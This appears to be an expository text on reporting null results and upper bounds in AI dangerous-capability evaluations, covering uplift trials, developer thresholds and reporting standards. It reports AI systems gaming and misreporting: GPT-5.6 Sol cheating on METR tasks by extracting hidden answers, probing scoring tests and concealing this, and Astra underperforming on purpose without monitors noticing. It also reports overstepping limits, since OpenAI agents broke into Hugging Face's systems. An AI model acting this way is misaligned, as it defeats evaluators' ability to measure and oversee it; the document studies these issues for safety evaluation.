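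The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million has about 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so doctoral biologists probably include none. Which group poses the greater risk depends on how much more likely a trained person is to succeed, which a trial of novices can't measure.

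Experts are harder to study because they differ so much in what they already know. One remedy is to give each expert two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's two results. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design with ten of their novices, who alternated between working with and without AI.

Like the upper bound on the average benefit of tutoring, the trial's bound of 5.4 points on the average rise is consistent with a large effect on a few novices. If AI helped only one novice in twenty, it could have raised those people's chance of success from 0% to 100% without exceeding the bound. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, such as people with more biology experience or higher scores on a reasoning test, and found none. But they could do this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the other tasks.

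### Whether to aim for a yes-or-no test

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three people with AI and one without it completed the three-day procedure at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

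Four of five participants with AI finished, compared with three of five without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 31 percentage points lower with AI to 60 points higher. Because three people without AI finished, the difference would not have been significant even if all five people with AI had. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

Besides objecting to the size of such studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a single test can't be informative because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to define. They want researchers to record where people make mistakes and how they respond to bad advice. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer could respond to such an observation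 by, for instance, having models refuse to give operating instructions for certain equipment.

Their argument is persuasive against treating a p-value above 0.05 as proof that a model is safe, but less so against measuring the size of the effect. Variation between people widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, as long as assignment is random. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much it helps, which a list of mistakes doesn't show. Hong and colleagues did both in one trial, publishing a primary result with an interval and a record of where people stopped.

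Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest putting about 1/p people in the AI group, where p is the chance that a determined actor gives up after a failure. If p is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. A 95% chance takes 299 people, as calculated earlier.

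Their more useful proposal is to split the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, whether or not they completed the previous one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who failed at cell culture never got to try virus production, so the result for virus production combines the effect of AI on both tasks. Giving those participants healthy cells and letting them continue would have separated the two effects and provided more data on one of the hardest steps.

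## What developers' reports say when a danger threshold is not reached

The developers of the most capable AI models have promised stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. When they release a model, they publish a system card, which describes how they tested it and gives their judgment on whether it has reached those levels. A developer who reports that a model is below a level is claiming that an upper bound on its capability is below some threshold, so readers need both the bound and the threshold to check the claim.

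### Thresholds in words and in numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
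| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
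| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

For the High level in biology, OpenAI specifies who is helped (novices with a basic technical background) and the baseline for comparison (the tools of 2021), but not how much help counts as meaningful. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the result of the laboratory trial in the previous section is below this level. The Critical level for cybersecurity has the same gap, because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems are "many".

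Only the Critical level for AI research contains a number that a measurement could be compared with. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress in four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024, which implies that a generation then took about 20 weeks. If the next generation took ten weeks, progress would be only twice as fast as in 2024. But a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months can be observed only after those months have passed, when the danger has already arrived. OpenAI therefore pairs this "lagging" indicator with a "leading" one, the superhuman research scientist, which it describes only in words. The speed of progress also depends on staff and computing power, so a company that has grown since 2024 would have to work out how much of any speed-up the model caused.

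OpenAI describes its levels in words and links them to test results through "indicative thresholds". These are scores, set in advance on particular tests, that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not only these scores, and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

### Scores below an indicative threshold

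OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of troubleshooting in biology that are relevant to the High level. Astra, the company's latest flagship model, refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated the model's score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
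| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra is above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are handled. After adjusting for refusals, Astra is above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concludes that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High.

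OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance, but the score allows for refusals and not for chance in the choice of questions. On the published protocols, 45.4% corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 108. If we treat the questions as a random sample of their kind, the one-sided 95% upper bound is just below 54%, so Astra stays just under the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of the scores of 19 scientists who took the test, which is roughly the fourth-best score. A different 19 would probably have produced a different threshold.

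OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model has to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. It gets 5,000 examples with known results and then ranks 1,100 others. Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real results, below the threshold of 0.600. If the 1,100 versions are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.57, so Astra is very probably below the threshold with this set-up.

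It remains doubtful whether 0.600 is the right threshold. OpenAI describes it as preliminary and based on guidance from internal and external experts. For the other three tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Someone who thought a correlation of 0.5 was already dangerous would reach the opposite conclusion from the same data. OpenAI argues that one of these tests, on predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited capability. As with the easy proxies discussed earlier, this inference holds only if the dangerous task requires the skill being tested.

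Astra's score on a test that OpenAI is retiring is even harder to interpret. Each question presented five candidate proteins, exactly one of which bound to its target, but the model wasn't told how many did. Astra scored 0%, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Someone who knew that only one candidate was right would score 20% on average by guessing. Astra's zero may therefore reflect the test's format more than the model's ability in biology. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model worked out the number of binders from a file setting whose name included "single_true".

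One AI research test uses 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra's score of 78% corresponds to 32 of them, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. The 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate on such bugs is about 88%. Readers can compare this bound with a threshold on the same test but not with the High level itself, because nobody has established what debugging score would show that a model is as useful as a mid-career engineer.

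### "Not reached", "cannot rule out" and "reached"

With an agreed threshold, a test can have three outcomes. Suppose the danger level is solving half of a large pool of hacking tasks, and evaluators draw 20 at random. If the model solves five or fewer, the 95% upper bound is below 50%, and they can report "not reached". If it solves 15 or more, the lower bound is above 50%, and they can report "reached". If it solves 6 to 14, the data are consistent with both, and the accurate verdict is "cannot rule out".

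The developer's policy for that middle range determines who carries the burden of proof. If safeguards apply only when the test shows that the model has reached the level, the evaluators have to prove danger, and a model that can solve 70% of the tasks would go without safeguards 58% of the time. If safeguards apply unless the test shows that the model is below the level, as in an equivalence test, the developer has to prove safety, and the same model would go without safeguards less than once in 20,000 tests.

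The price is false alarms, which here means safeguards for a model that is really below the level.

| True success rate | False alarms with 20 tasks | False alarms with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | almost none |
| 30% | 58% | under 1% |
| 45% | 94% | 76% |

A larger test removes most false alarms for models well below the threshold, but false alarms remain common for a model just below it, even with 100 tasks.

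The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In Kaur's earlier example, releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so a policy of delaying is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 100 needless delays for every danger it catches. That example started from even odds of danger, so the evidence had to favour safety by 100 to 1 to justify release. If the initial probability of danger is only 10%, the evidence has to favour safety by about 11 to 1.

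OpenAI went through this sequence with Astra's cyber capability in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra does meet it.

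OpenAI acted before that last step. In August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. That summer OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because of an incident separate from the verdict, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

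Astra's safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks that have little to do with security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. Much of this disruption would have been unnecessary if Astra had been below the Critical level.

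OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that the alarm was right. One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are false. In biology, the doubt has lasted much longer. OpenAI described its preparations for the High level in June 2025. In September 2026, it was still treating Astra as High only as a precaution, and said further laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

"Cannot rule out" is a cautious verdict, but it conveys little about the model. A developer can say it truthfully after running almost no tests, or after running hundreds and finding the model right at the threshold. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developer also reports what the tests did rule out.

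"Reached" is the easiest of the three to support, because a few successes can outweigh many failures. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

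Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. No successes in seven gives a 95% upper bound of 35% on the success rate. With only that evidence, a developer might have been tempted to report that the threshold had not been reached. But OpenAI's experts found the capability using other targets and a different set-up, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model working together. Whether a browser and an operating system, along with the less hardened systems that Irregular tested, amount to "many" is still a matter of judgement.

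### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Sometimes the measurement is too unstable to give a bound. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, defined here as the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers designed to reveal the tests used to score it.

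The result depends on how those attempts count.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, but a model may also cheat on a task it could have finished honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data on several long tasks, the tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the interval is then 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

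The cautious way to set an upper bound is to count doubtful attempts as successes, as OpenAI does with refusals. That gives a usable figure on the biology questions, but on METR's tasks it gives an estimate far beyond what the tasks can measure, so the data provide no upper bound. The 40 hours at the top of the first interval would be an upper bound only if the model could not have honestly completed any of the tasks where its attempts were doubtful. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

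METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI research. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This approach is reasonable, but the trend is least useful when a model makes a sudden jump, which is when a warning would matter most. The other scores could reveal a jump, but they came from the developer. Even a stable time horizon would have needed further argument to support the conclusion, since OpenAI doesn't define the Critical level in hours.

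OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and informally understood the review to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal it, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide them. The data alone wouldn't show whether the model misbehaved less or hid it better. Low test scores have the same problem. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to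 evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, though it found this in adversarial tests, not in ordinary use.

### Do the reports support their verdicts?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models up to mid-2025. His main complaint is that the companies reported strong results but concluded that the models were not dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

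OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests. It described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain how it knew that o3 had not yet reached that point. In cybersecurity, it cited insufficient success in professional-level hacking exercises, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest safety, but Stein-Perlman could find no statement of what results would have led the company to conclude otherwise. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman objects that being less capable than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe.

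He also calls two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, one for a set of questions about bioweapons and the other for the company's own uplift experiment. An uplift threshold set as a multiple of what people achieve without AI may be impossible to reach. If the comparison group scores 25% of the available marks, no model can raise that more than fourfold, so even a very dangerous model could not reach a fivefold threshold.

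He thinks weak elicitation also makes the reported scores too low. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had measured 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for the older version is ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on AI research to allow the model several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

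One reader replied under the post that very high thresholds may be justified. Tests seldom require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a high score may be poor evidence of how useful the model is in practice. If so, low scores would be weaker evidence of safety for the same reason, at least where a real attacker could make up for what the model lacks.

Kaur checked whether the reports contain the numbers a reader needs to calculate a bound. The preliminary review covered nine documents published between 2023 and May 2025 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result, the Claude 2 result described earlier, came with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the documents included a measure of how strongly the trials resembled one another, so even that result gives a bound only if the prompts were independent.

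Both reviews predate the 2026 reports, which include some of the information the reviews found missing. OpenAI now gives exact counts for several of Astra's cyber tests. For the biology tests, it gives the thresholds, explains where they came from and states how many Astra passed. A reader can now dispute the verdict on Critical biology by disputing a threshold, which was hardly possible with the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised. There is still little explanation of how a score above or below a threshold translates into danger.

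### The case for judgement

Developers have reasons for not tying a verdict to a single number. A threshold defined in words can outlast the tests used to assess it. OpenAI has retired the hacking exercises it used to assess the High level because its models now do too well on them. If the level had been defined as a score on those exercises, OpenAI would have had to redefine it or keep a threshold that no longer distinguished between models. Extra evidence can also expose a misleading test. Astra got a perfect score on one set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI noticed that the model had sometimes recalled a published flaw. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

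Exact thresholds can also be arbitrary. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes trying to set them with a team at Anthropic. They considered calling a model worrying if it had certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability together, but the combinations became a mess that they felt unable to defend. Many individual tasks were no better, because small details of the set-up made them trivial or impossible. For example, misleading someone is easy if the person doesn't care about the answer and very hard if the person is an expert, and nobody knew which a real attack would involve.

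Their alternative was to work backwards from the harm. They measured how often a model could sabotage a single piece of work without its overseer becoming suspicious, and used those rates to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use. The yearly risk that people will accept then determines the threshold for a single interaction. Suppose there are 200,000 interactions and one successful sabotage would be a disaster. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the rate per interaction must be below about 1 in 20 million. A threshold set this way is no longer arbitrary, but testing it directly would take about 60 million trials without a successful sabotage, more than any evaluator could run. Duvenaud himself thought the new tests were still toys in some important sense and did not settle where thresholds should be.

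OpenAI's remaining reason is that details can help attackers. It assessed its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed the scenarios only to selected outsiders. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. This is a good reason to keep scenarios and attack methods secret, but it doesn't apply to most thresholds. For example, OpenAI has published that it would start to worry at a correlation of 0.600, and an attacker learns nothing useful from that figure.

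## Writing the statement

Many readers will see only one sentence about a null result, so that sentence has to say how large the effect could still be. For the small tutoring trial, supposing that the tutoring lasted one term, it could read:

> One term of tutoring raised the average score on a 100-point test by at most 3.8 points compared with no tutoring (one-sided 95% upper bound). A smaller gain, no gain or a loss remains possible. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5.0 points.

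This statement gives the quantity, the upper bound, the confidence level, the conditions tested, the detection limit and the effects that remain possible. The final clause is there because a hurried reader can easily mistake a small bound, such as "at most 3.8 points", for "no effect". If a loss would matter as much as a gain, the statement should give the two-sided interval instead of the upper bound.

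*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of whether AI helps people, gives reviewers a similar sentence with blanks to fill in. For the laboratory trial described earlier, a reviewer would write that access to mid-2025 models changed novices' completion of the core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone, and that applying this to other people or models needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this template probably goes beyond what the study supports.

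That form suits a trial that found an effect, because it starts with the estimate. After a null result, a reader might take −1.4 to mean that AI made people slightly worse, so it is better to start with the bound. The form also has no blank for the detection limit, which the guidelines put in a separate sentence.

### What a full report needs

Behind the sentence there should be a report that lets readers recalculate the bound or dispute it. It needs eight pieces of information:

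- The trial unit, such as a question, a run or a person. "0 of 500" could mean 500 people or 50 people who each tried ten times.
- The exact counts. "Under 1%" could mean none of 100, with an upper bound of 2.95%, or 9 of 1,000, with an upper bound of 1.6%.
- The dependence between trials. Suppose a model answers 48 questions ten times each and gets about 47% right. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, but treating the 480 answers as independent gives 4.5.
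- The planned threshold, with the date when someone set it and the reason for it. If nobody set one, the report should say so.
- The positive control, with the number of control runs and how many showed the effect. Otherwise readers can't tell an absent effect from a procedure that doesn't work.
- The elicitation and its budget, including prompts, tools, extra training, tokens, working time and which safeguards were on. The bound applies only to that set-up.
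- The model version and the dates of testing, so that readers can tell whether the bound applies to the model they are using.
- Every outcome tested, including those that did show an effect. A reader who sees one bound can't otherwise know whether it was the lowest of twenty.

### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. A report gets one point, half a point or none on each of 28 criteria. If it falls short on any of them, McCaslin and colleagues consider it insufficient for independent scrutiny. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks if the developer describes it well.

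Kaur's template is shorter and deals specifically with null results. Evaluators fill it in once for each kind of harm and each model. The table compares both with the trial guidelines.

| Field | STREAM | Trial guidelines | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | Number of questions and runs | Unit of randomisation and group sizes | Yes |
| Exact counts | Scores, but not counts | Statistics that others can pool | Yes |
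| Dependence between trials | No | Yes, for clustered designs | Yes |
| Planned threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detection limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive control | No | No | Yes |
| Elicitation and budget | Yes | Prompts and settings, but no budget | Type of procedure only |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dates of testing | No | Study period | No |
| Every outcome tested | Important evidence only | Yes | One form per kind of harm |

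A report could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria without showing how strongly the trials resembled one another, which readers need to know to calculate a correct bound. Kaur's template would let readers calculate the bound, but they might not know which version of the model it applied to or how many tokens the model could use. A developer reporting a null result should therefore combine the two. None of the three includes the expected bound, which a report should add whenever some events would occur without an effect.

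Two entries in Kaur's template need care. The template allows evaluators to estimate the correlation between trials from the run itself, which is impossible if every trial failed. Its "observed power" field refers to power against an effect chosen in advance, not the misleading calculation that Hoenig and Heisey criticised.

The trial guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, so that false positives in early studies don't set bad precedents. That makes sense for a claim that AI raises productivity, but in a search for dangerous uplift it makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect. If the small tutoring trial used a one-sided level of 0.005 instead of 0.05, its chance of detecting a gain of 5 points would fall from 80% to 47%. Researchers looking for a danger should choose the level by weighing missed dangers against false alarms. They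 should also plan an equivalence test, which the guidelines suggest considering.

### What is costly or sensitive to publish

Evaluators already have the trial unit, counts, version and dates, so publishing them costs almost nothing. The expensive items require more testing. For a positive control, someone may have to train a reference model and then keep it secure. Human comparisons also cost money. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for a test lasting up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses.

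The trial guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better figure exists. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% power at a two-sided level of 0.005 takes about 300 people per group, while the laboratory trial had 77 in its larger group. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet their demands, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They still reject a lighter version, on the grounds that strength in one part of a study can't make up for a gap in another.

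An example question might describe a dangerous procedure, and an elicitation prompt might show users how to get past safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing one example question with the hazardous details removed. McCaslin and colleagues let developers give sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Developers can also register a secret threshold with such a body before the test, so that outsiders can confirm it was set in advance.

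*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Example questions and detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the weakest items in all three. For a null result, the missing elicitation details matter more. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more resources and the best of five answers. If the danger threshold were 60%, the verdict would depend on which conditions the developer used.

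### Rewriting a study of 102 patients

In *Use of Confidence Intervals in Interpreting Nonstatistically Significant Results*, Hawkins and Samuels discuss a study of 102 patients whose thyroid cancer had persisted or returned. All had another operation, and some also received radioactive iodine. The hazard ratio for recurrence, the rate with iodine divided by the rate without it, was 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 2.98.

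The surgeons who ran the study concluded that iodine was "not associated with a significant prolongation of recurrence-free survival" and added, "A difference of less than 22% remains possible." The 22% came from a power calculation and was the difference in recurrences that the study had 80% power to detect, but the surgeons used this detection limit as if it were an upper bound.

The interval is also compatible with larger differences. If 30% of patients not given iodine had a recurrence, a hazard ratio of 2.98 would mean a recurrence in about 65% of those given it, a difference of 35 percentage points.

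To correct the statement, we can first replace the 22% with the interval. Hawkins and Samuels suggest writing that the outcomes were consistent with hazard ratios from 0.43 (lower risk) to 2.98 (higher risk). Few patients know what a hazard ratio is, so we can then translate the two ends into a rate 57% lower and a rate about three times as high.

Hawkins and Samuels, like Hoenig and Heisey, would not report power, but someone deciding whether to run a similar study would want the detection limit on the same scale as the result. The width of the interval implies that the study had 80% power only for reductions in the recurrence rate of about 75% or more.

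The last correction concerns the design. The researchers looked back at treatments that patients had already received, and the interval doesn't allow for differences between those who received iodine and those who didn't. The statement becomes:

> In a retrospective study of 102 patients, the recurrence rate after another operation could have been anywhere from 57% lower to about three times as high with radioactive iodine as without it (95% interval for the hazard ratio, 0.43 to 2.98). The study had 80% power to detect a reduction of about 75%. Treatment was not randomized, so differences between the patients may also have affected the result.

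Hawkins and Samuels also recommend setting a smallest effect of concern before the analysis. This threshold was not set here, but that makes little difference because the interval is so wide that it would contain almost any reasonable choice.

### Rewriting "0 successes in 60 runs"

Suppose an evaluation report says: "The model is unable to break into a corporate network (0 successes in 60 runs)." The count is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to do this. With no successes in 60 independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 4.9%.

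The bound also depends on how the 60 runs were divided among exercises. If the model made 60 fresh attempts at one exercise, 4.9% is its bound for that exercise. If it tried 12 exercises five times each, the bound applies to the average over such exercises and could be as high as 22% if all five attempts at an exercise always have the same result.

"A corporate network" is also too broad if the model attacked one practice network built for the test. The report should name the exercise, the model version, the tools and the budget, and give the result of a positive control.

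With invented details filled in, the statement could be:

> In March 2026, version 2.1 of the model failed all 60 independent runs at one network-intrusion exercise, with safeguards off and a limit of 5 million tokens per run. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate per run is 4.9%. If the rate had been 2.6%, there would have been an 80% chance of at least one success in the 60 runs. A reference model known to have the capability succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the same set-up. Success rates below 4.9% remain possible, and the evaluators did not test larger budgets or other networks.

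For readers worried about persistent attackers, the report should add that ten independent attempts at a 4.9% success rate give a 39% chance of at least one success.

### Rewriting "does not provide meaningful uplift"

A system card might say, "The model does not provide meaningful uplift to novices." This leaves out the task, the comparison group and the data, all of which the developer may be able to supply. It also leaves out how much uplift would be meaningful, which perhaps nobody has decided.

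Suppose the developer ran a trial in which 24 of 100 novices with the model completed a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, compared with 20 of 100 who had only the internet. The estimated rise is 4 percentage points, and the upper bound is 13.6. As a ratio, the estimate is 1.2 and the upper bound is 1.9.

It would be tempting to finish by writing that these figures are "below the level of concern". But no such level exists, and if the developer chose one now, it would be choosing with the results in view. The statement should say that the scale is missing:

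> In a randomised trial in May 2026, 24 of 100 novices with the model and 20 of 100 with only the internet completed a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 13.6 percentage points for the increase in the completion rate and 1.9 for the ratio of the two rates. The trial had 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to about 36%. The developer has not defined how much uplift would be meaningful, so this trial cannot show whether the model provides that much.

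Readers can now apply their own thresholds for concern. The trial provides good evidence that the model doesn't double novices' success rate, at least on this task, but not that it adds fewer than 10 successes per 100 novices. If the developer never ran a trial, it should say that it did not measure uplift and then report what the other tests showed.

*Communicating evidence*, a guide by OES, a US government team that evaluates public programmes, sorts null results into "no meaningful effect" and "inconclusive". Both labels require a smallest effect of concern, so neither can be used here. When that effect is specified, OES compares it with the detection limit at 80% power and then checks the confidence interval.

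If the interval and the detection limit support different conclusions, the statement should be based on the interval. OES gives the example of an information campaign whose effect on successful applications has an interval from −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The interval includes effects above 1 point, the smallest effect of concern, so the result doesn't support "no meaningful effect", even though the stated detection limit is 0.5 points. That limit is also too low, because an interval that wide implies a detection limit of about 1.4 points.

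### Combining null results

Several inconclusive studies can be informative when combined. If three evaluators each record no successes in 60 runs of the same exercise, with the same model and set-up, they can add their counts to get no successes in 180 runs. This gives an upper bound of 1.7%, whereas averaging the three separate bounds would still give 4.9%.

For estimates with standard errors, the usual method gives more weight to more precise studies:

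combined estimate = Σ(x/s²) / Σ(1/s²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/s²)

Combining the estimates from several null results can provide evidence of an effect. Suppose four tutoring trials each find a gain of 2.5 points with a standard error of 2. None reaches the detection threshold of 3.3 points, so a reviewer who counted verdicts would report four failures. The combined estimate is still 2.5 points, but its standard error is 1, which lowers the threshold to 1.6 points, well below the estimate. The upper bound also falls, from 5.8 points to 4.1. Under the trial guidelines, researchers should publish averages, standard deviations, group sizes and the correlation within clusters so that others can combine their results.

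The formula assumes that every study measures the same effect. That assumption often fails for AI evaluations because evaluators use different tools. Suppose a model fails 60 runs with basic tools and succeeds in 2 of 20 with better ones. Pooling the runs gives 2 of 80 and an upper bound of 7.7%. An attacker would use the better tools, and the bound from those 20 runs alone is 28%.

Unpublished results cause a similar problem. Suppose five teams make 60 runs each. Four see no successes and publish, while the fifth sees two and doesn't publish. The published runs give an upper bound of 1.2%, but all 300 runs together give 2.1%.

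More tests also add little if they all fail for the same reason. Kaur considers a model that recognises when it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Every result then depends on that one decision, so all the results together can provide no more evidence about the danger than the decision does. Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a benchmark score and an uplift trial, and doubts that a simple total would work in real safety arguments. Until someone solves this, a report should give a separate bound for each kind of evidence and explain in words how they support the conclusion.

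### When a bound has gone out of date

The 1887 bound on the Earth's motion through the ether still holds. A bound on an AI model's success rate also remains true for the version and set-up that evaluators tested, but people may soon be using a different one. Developers update models, users build better tools and computing power becomes cheaper. In uplift trials, the comparison also changes as the internet available to people without the model improves.

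SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives the information readers need to date it. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of a model in development) with the filter on biological content switched off. These details show users of the released model that SecureBio tested something slightly different. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to estimate how much the released version differs in capability.

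They also want developers to predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months through better elicitation, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the model's weights. Developers can use this prediction to set an expiry date for a bound. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is 60% and the upper bound on a model's score is 50%. In one of STREAM's invented examples, users are expected to improve performance 1.3-fold within three to four months. The same improvement would raise the bound to 65%, so the claim that the model is below the threshold should expire before then.

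Besides the date, the report should list the events that would require a new test, such as an update to the weights, a large increase in the token budget or a published method that raises scores on similar tasks. The date isn't enough because a new tool might appear the week after the test. After any of these events, the old bound should be in the past tense, as in "In March 2026, the upper bound was 4.9%."

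### How a summary loses the bound

A bound can be lost when a result is restated just twice. The technical report on the 60 runs gives an upper bound of 4.9%. The summary correctly says that evaluators observed no successful attacks, but it omits the number of runs, so readers can no longer calculate the bound. The press release then says that the model can't carry out such attacks.

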